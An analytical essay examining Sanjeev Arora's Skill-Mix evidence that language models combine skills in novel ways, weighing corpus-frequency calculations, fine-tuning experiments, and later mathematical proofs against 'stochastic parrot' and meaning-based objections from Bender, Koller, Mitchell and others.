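The five-skill calculation no longer guarantees that a third of the successes are new if the corpus is just 20% larger than assumed, or if the average skill is just 4% more common. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* gives the 11% figure for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens and notes that GPT-4 may have trained on more. The six-skill result is much more robust and still holds if the corpus is ten times larger.

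A less obvious problem is that the researchers measured frequencies in three-sentence passages, but an answer with six skills may have five sentences. If skills and topics become more common in proportion to length, $B_6$ rises about 36-fold. The six-skill guarantee also holds after this increase, but not if the corpus is ten times larger too.

The last row of the table, which drops the requirement that the topic match, matters most for judging whether the answers are new. Without that requirement, the corpus could contain about 31 passages for every combination of five skills, and nearly one for every two combinations of six. The calculation therefore does not rule out that GPT-4 had seen these skills together before and only moved them to a new topic. Rewriting a passage about politics as one about beekeeping, with all its skills intact, is more than copying but less than the theory predicts,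 since the theory concerns new combinations of the skills themselves. With seven skills, the corpus could contain only 0.006 passages per combination even when the topic need not match, so a current model that often managed seven would make a much stronger case.

Independence is harder to check. Yu and colleagues confirmed it only for pairs of skills, because testing larger groups takes far more computation. With six skills, the conclusion that one third of the answers are new fails if the skills all occur together more than about 54 times as often as they assume. That could happen if each of the 15 possible pairs occurred together about 30% more often than chance and the effects multiplied. A 30% excess would be hard to notice, because a typical pair should appear together in only about one passage in 5,000. Passages dense with argument or rhetoric probably do contain several of these skills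 at once.

GPT-4's scores are also uncertain. The strictest results appear to come from the original 100 requests after removing those that contain a common skill, and the code that Yu and colleagues released has an option to do this. About 39 of 100 random five-skill requests would remain, and about 32 of 100 with six skills. The 12% score for five skills would then represent about five successes, and the 8% for six skills only two or three. With five successes in 41 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 4% to 26%, and its lower end is below the 7% that could already be in the corpus. Sampling error matters less for six skills, because even a true rate of 1% would leave about 90% of the successes new, provided that the successes are real and the other assumptions hold.

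The calculation makes it likely that GPT-4 satisfied some requests that had no match in its training data, and the evidence comes mainly from requests to combine six skills. The calculation can't support a precise percentage, and the paper's word "guarantee" is too strong.

### Teaching small models to combine skills

For the 2024 fine-tuning experiment in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Arora and four colleagues collected 13,957 GPT-4 answers that had earned full marks, each displaying one, two or three skills. The examples with two or three skills used only the 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers held back the other 48, which include logic, theory of mind and physical knowledge, for testing. They split the skills by category because a random split could have put closely related skills on both sides. But the single-skill examples covered all 101 skills,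 so the models practised the held-out skills during fine-tuning, though never in combination.

Fine-tuning raised the full-marks rate of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat from 4% to 37% on combinations of three held-out skills with held-out topics, and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, another small open model, from 8% to 49%. Both models also improved on combinations of four skills, although no fine-tuning example combined more than three: LLaMA went from 1% to 9% and Mistral from 1% to 26%. Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't predict the four-skill improvement, because it covers only combinations as large as those in the training texts.

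To test whether the models had only become better at each individual skill, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on the single-skill examples alone. Its success rate with one held-out skill rose from 46% to 87%, but with three it rose only from 4% to 5%. The same training raised Mistral's success rate with three skills from 8% to 20%, so practice on single skills explains part of that model's gain. Examples that combined more skills also helped more than a larger number of simpler ones. When the test drew on all the skills, LLaMA reached 11% with four skills after training on 8,000 examples that included some three-skill texts, compared with 1% after training on about 10,000 examples with at most two skills each.

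The paper interprets this as the models learning a "meta-skill" of combining skills. But the same group had earlier described a similar experiment as a demonstration of cramming. In the ICLR version of the Skill-Mix paper, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 878 good two-skill answers by GPT-4. Its two-skill rate rose from 5% to 31%, slightly above that of the model ten times its size, but its ability to chat seemed to get worse. The risk of cramming was one reason they kept most of the skills secret.

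The 2024 experiment has better controls, which make pure memorisation of combinations an unlikely explanation. They don't show whether the model gained a general ability to combine skills or learned how to write a good Skill-Mix answer. The fine-tuning examples used the test's two-round format, and GPT-4 had selected them using the test's marking scheme. A model could learn from them to pack several devices into a short text and make each one easy to spot, which would help with unfamiliar skills too. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus regrade the answers in case GPT-4's marking favoured its own style. Claude gave higher marks overall and confirmed most of GPT-4's full marks, but it applied the same criteria. An improvement on a task that needs several skills and looks nothing like Skill-Mix would be better evidence, and the paper acknowledges that its skills are "near relatives".

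The fine-tuned models also fell short of the group's own threshold for novelty on held-out skills and topics. With common skills removed, the threshold for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens is a score above 11% on five-skill requests. After the researchers added about 1,000 four-skill examples to the fine-tuning data, LLaMA scored 16% and Mistral 23% on skills and topics combined in training, but 5% and 2% on held-out ones.

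## Whether combining skills in new ways amounts to understanding

Even if GPT-4 wrote correct combinations of skills that were missing from its training data, that would not settle whether it understood what it wrote. Arora's best-known supporters were talking about the novelty of the combinations. Quanta Magazine quoted Hinton as saying that they "almost certainly did not occur" in GPT-4's training text, and Bubeck called the ability to make them "the essence of creativity". Bubeck has since said that benchmarks do not show understanding at all. In a March 2025 debate with Bender, summarised in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he placed understanding "in the eye of the beholder" and said that people can judge it only by probing a system to see how deep it goes.

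Arora conceded to Quanta that the work argues for originality and not accuracy, and added that a model asked for something nobody has written "has to hallucinate". This does no harm in a Skill-Mix answer, because a claim about an invented duelist's reputation can't be false. But a person who understands a subject can usually tell a true statement about it from a false one. Skill-Mix doesn't test for that, so the case for understanding relies on other evidence.

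### World models, metacognition and self-improvement

A world model is an internal picture of how things behave, which a system can use to work out what would happen in an unfamiliar situation. Arora suggested in 2023 that random combinations could begin to test for one, giving the request about ancient Mesopotamia as an example. The idea is sound in principle, because a scene with several arbitrary constraints can go wrong in many ways (a Sumerian merchant might consult a printed book), so a model that knew only which words go together should often make mistakes. However, one reasonable answer doesn't show how often a model fails, and success at one kind of simulation may not carry over to another. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests language models as "world models" in a related sense, as simulators of an environment in text. GPT-6 Astra passed 148 of its 224 items on access control, while the next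 best model passed 20. But across the whole benchmark, Astra failed 192 items that some other model passed.

By 2025 Arora was putting more weight on metacognition. The main evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Aniket Didolkar, Arora and others, who had a strong model label mathematics problems by the skill each one needs, then group the labels into broader families. Models solved more problems when they were first given worked examples with the same label. Also in 2024, Simran Kaur and colleagues used skill labels to make training data. As Balsinde describes it, they had GPT-4o list the skills needed for following instructions, drew pairs of them at random, and had the model write a user's request and a reply that displayed both skills. A chat model based on Llama 3 performed about as well as the leading models of the time after training on 4,000 of these examples, orders of magnitude fewer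 than usual. The comparison used benchmarks of chat quality, so it doesn't mean the small model had as much knowledge.

Useful labels show that a model has learned distinctions that matter for solving problems, which is hard to explain as mere copying. They are weaker evidence that the model can think about its own thinking, because textbooks also sort exercises by technique. A model could learn from textbooks to recognise a type of problem without any access to how its own network solves it.

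More recently, in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), He, Yang and colleagues, including Arora, trained small open models to name the skill for each step of a long task before answering, and rewarded correct names as well as correct answers. On held-out tasks of the same kind, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score rose from 34.4% to 68.4%. Naming the right skill seems to help, but the researchers taught the models to do this, whereas Arora had said that metacognition appears to arise spontaneously.

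Self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own correct answers, is a better argument against copying. Google DeepMind used it for AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, with an automatic grader to identify the correct answers. Even if a model solves a problem on only 5% of attempts, 64 attempts will yield at least one correct answer 96% of the time. According to Balsinde, this training also improves performance on questions and topics the model did not train on. If a model could only repeat its training text, it would learn nothing new from its own answers. This is presumably why Arora thinks the practice makes no sense on the parrot view.

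A less crude version of that view can partly explain this. The grader adds information from outside the model by separating right answers from wrong ones, and training could just make the model's better habits more frequent. Improvement on unfamiliar topics suggests that some of these habits are general methods, but a model could use a general method to produce correct answers without grasping what the words mean. Balsinde also reports that researchers had noticed more hallucination in reasoning models trained this way, and that it was unclear whether the problem was inherent.

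Arora's talk also drew on a 2023 experiment by Collin Burns and colleagues, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers became more accurate than its teacher. A model that only copied would have reproduced the teacher's mistakes. Balsinde writes that a model with enough capacity gains "some level of understanding" even from flawed data, but adds that Arora and his co-authors found the same effect in simpler models, so it may not require real understanding.

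### Which parrot claims this evidence reaches

People now use "stochastic parrot" for many different claims. Arora's evidence is strong against the claim that a model only looks up which words tend to follow which, but weaker against the claim that a model's competence collapses on unfamiliar material. It has little bearing on the claims that a model's words have no link to the world and that whatever happens inside it isn't reasoning. No test of ability could answer someone who thinks that only speakers who can be held accountable really use language, because that objection is about a model's place in society. The skeptics discussed below were writing about language models in general, not replying to Arora.

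### Can a model learn meaning from text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ between expressions and the communicative intents they can evoke. To understand an expression $e$ is to recover the intent $i$ behind it. Intents concern something outside language, such as physical objects or an abstract world like a computer's file system. A model trained only on text is given expressions without the intents paired with them, so on this account no amount of text can teach it $M$.

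Skill-Mix doesn't contradict any of this. Bender and Koller granted from the start that their octopus, which impersonates an islander after studying telegraph messages, could "produce new sentences" like the islander's. The octopus struggles when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, because it has never connected the words "coconut" or "rope" with any object. It can reply "Cool idea, great job!", but only because the islander will read meaning into the reply.

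Arora's work weakens one step of Bender and Koller's argument. They think the octopus couldn't keep up the pretence indefinitely without learning meaning, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Arora and Goyal's theory describes an alternative to memorising, in which a model learns skills and can then handle far more combinations of them than it has seen. The octopus might therefore fool people for much longer than Bender and Koller expected, though it still wouldn't know what a coconut is.

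Better performance alone would probably not change their minds. They admit that accurate translation by a system trained only on text would seem to contradict their argument, but say the argument would then imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

A more promising reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus argument is that, by their own account, it covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from records of whether conversations succeeded, or from computer code accompanied by tests of what it should do, provided that developers had equipped the model to interpret the tests. Today's chatbots also train on images, human ratings and automatically graded answers. A grader that runs code or checks a proof links the text to whether it works. Self-improvement with such graders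 therefore challenges the octopus argument more directly than Skill-Mix does, because the octopus had no such signal. It is still unclear how much meaning a model can learn from being told that an answer is correct.

In the 2025 debate, Bender still held that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its readers make sense of it. According to the Computer History Museum, she also said that machine understanding is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, based on open data. This is a fair complaint about Skill-Mix, since OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data and Yu and colleagues had to use a substitute corpus. But access to that data would settle only whether GPT-4's answers were new, not whether it understood them.

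### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Other skeptics worry about how a model gets its answers. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) give the example of BERT, an early language model that scored close to humans on a test of choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the answer. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that much larger models can exploit correlations too subtle for people to notice. They think human understanding rests on concepts, compact causal models that let a person predict and explain a great deal from little data. People who design tests for humans may assume that the test-taker has such concepts.

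Skill-Mix is harder to pass using shortcuts than a multiple-choice test, because no single cue satisfies a request for five random skills. Still, a model could learn the wording typical of each skill, and a grader that looked for the same wording would reward it. Arora and Goyal's theory can't rule this out, since it leaves out the network's inner workings. In 2025 Arora described a network as a population of small "experts" whose interactions extract the meaning of a new text. This may be what happens inside the network, but evidence for it would have to come from examining networks directly.

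A test of understanding can also demand too much of the inner process. *Against LLM reductionism* disputes the argument that LLMs lack understanding because what they do is "shallow" or just pattern matching. The essay distinguishes this argument from cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that the models are unreliable and untruthful. His complaint is easier to test because it concerns results. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves wonder whether "shortcut" is still the right word if statistical correlations produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, and suggest this could be a "new, nonhuman form of understanding". If so, Arora's results would be evidence of it, and the dispute would be about how general the abilities are.

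### How far the competence extends

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) defend the middle position that models extrapolate from their training data and that the prompt directs them to the relevant part of it. For example, a model that sees "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" answers 12 because it has picked up the rule of adding one to the sum. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say this refutes the parrot view, since the most likely continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11. Their argument seems to overlook the two earlier examples, which make 12 the likely continuation. The model has done more than copy, but its answer is also what a good next-word predictor should give.

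They borrow a scale from education research in which "understanding" includes explaining, classifying and summarising, and "applying" means using knowledge on a new kind of problem. They credit LLMs with some understanding in this sense but deny that they can apply it. Much of their evidence comes from old models. In one study, the best models scored 0.4 at spotting a social blunder in a story, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. In another, GPT-4 solved 35.6% of simple planning problems about stacking blocks, compared with 78% for people. When researchers replaced the usual words with unrelated ones but kept the structure of the problems the same, the success rate without a worked example fell to zero. This last result best supports the view that the models copy, because a model that had learned to plan should have coped better with new names.

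Newer models still lose accuracy when they have to switch between skills. Arora and colleagues built tasks of two to ten steps in which each step needs a skill from a different field and uses the previous answer. For example, a model might derive a quantity and then use it to plan a schedule. Across five fields, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 75.0% when tested on one skill at a time and 70.7% on the mixed tasks. GPT-5.5 fell from 72.8% to 68.2%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 28.4% to 15.8%. The two large models lost about 6% of their single-skill accuracy, and the small one lost 44%. The models' most common mistake was to keep using the skill from the previous step.

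This is roughly what Arora and Goyal's theory predicts, since competence at combinations trails competence at single skills and catches up with scale. But He and colleagues also write that combining skills in a chain of reasoning "does not emerge from strong per-skill training alone", so a model that gets better at single skills won't necessarily get better at combining them. The gap gives little support to the view that the models are copying, because the researchers had newly composed the tasks and the large models did nearly as well on them. It is also weak evidence about whether the models grasp meaning, because people who understand two subjects also make mistakes when they switch between them.

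### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics now provides much stronger evidence of novelty than Skill-Mix. In September 2025 Arora predicted superhuman AI and, according to Skuse, said that "math is the likely first domain because of verified answers". Arora rejected the objection that Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the hardness of some computations would prevent this. Those results show that no machine can settle every mathematical question, but an AI mathematician only has to do better than humans. Skuse suggested that AI might surpass human mathematicians in five to ten years.

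Progress has been faster than that. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 mathematics papers that OpenAI released at once. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers and related objects. On 23 November both Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem.

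Valiant's conjecture concerns the permanent of an $n \times n$ table of numbers, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations, and OpenAI proved a weaker bound with $5/4$ in place of $4/3$. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of $n$, because $n^c$ equals $\exp(c \log n)$.

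Nobody had proved these statements before, so the models cannot have copied the proofs from their training data. This argument against copying requires neither a substitute corpus nor the assumption that skills occur independently. It also fills the gap that Arora conceded in Skill-Mix, since a proof has to be correct as well as original. Arora's forecast that mathematics would come first looks accurate. But a few famous results do not meet his definition of a superhuman mathematician, which is an AI that can prove more theorems than humans have. Nor do the proofs by themselves show that self-improvement produced the models' ability.

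Mathematical proofs are weaker evidence against the reading of "stochastic parrot" that concerns meaning, because form counts for more in mathematics than in any other field. A proof checker verifies each step by rule, and nobody thinks the checker understands the theorem. Yang-Hui He, who works on AI in mathematics, told a Heidelberg audience that generative AI was doing mathematics well "without any understanding of mathematics", according to Physics World. At the same event, Arora said that AI is better than humans because "it's basically tireless". If stamina explains much of the success, the proofs are evidence of effective search as much as of insight. But there are too many possible arguments for blind search to work, so something in the model must steer it towards promising ideas, and some people would call that understanding.

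Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do new things. That suggests a practical test of whether a model can apply an idea from one of its own proofs to a different problem. Success would show the kind of understanding that mathematicians value in one another, but it wouldn't satisfy Bender and Koller's definition unless the model also connected its symbols with what they stand for.

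### The words "skill" and "metacognition"

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. They object to describing software in words for human thought, such as "skills" and "reasoning". They revive the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 suggestion that a programmer who has called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands.

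Parts of Arora's case easily pass the test of replacing a suggestive term with a neutral one. In the theory, a skill is only a point joined to some texts, so calling it G0034 would not change the theorem. In Skill-Mix, a metaphor is a feature of the text that readers can check for themselves, whatever produced it. "Metacognition" does worse, because the method would be just as useful for training models if it were called "labelling problems by type", but that name doesn't suggest a mind examining itself.

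Bender and Inie mainly worry that describing these systems in human terms makes people trust them too much and hides the responsibility of the companies that build them. They could be right about this even if the models do understand something. That a term misleads people is therefore not evidence that the models lack the ability it describes.
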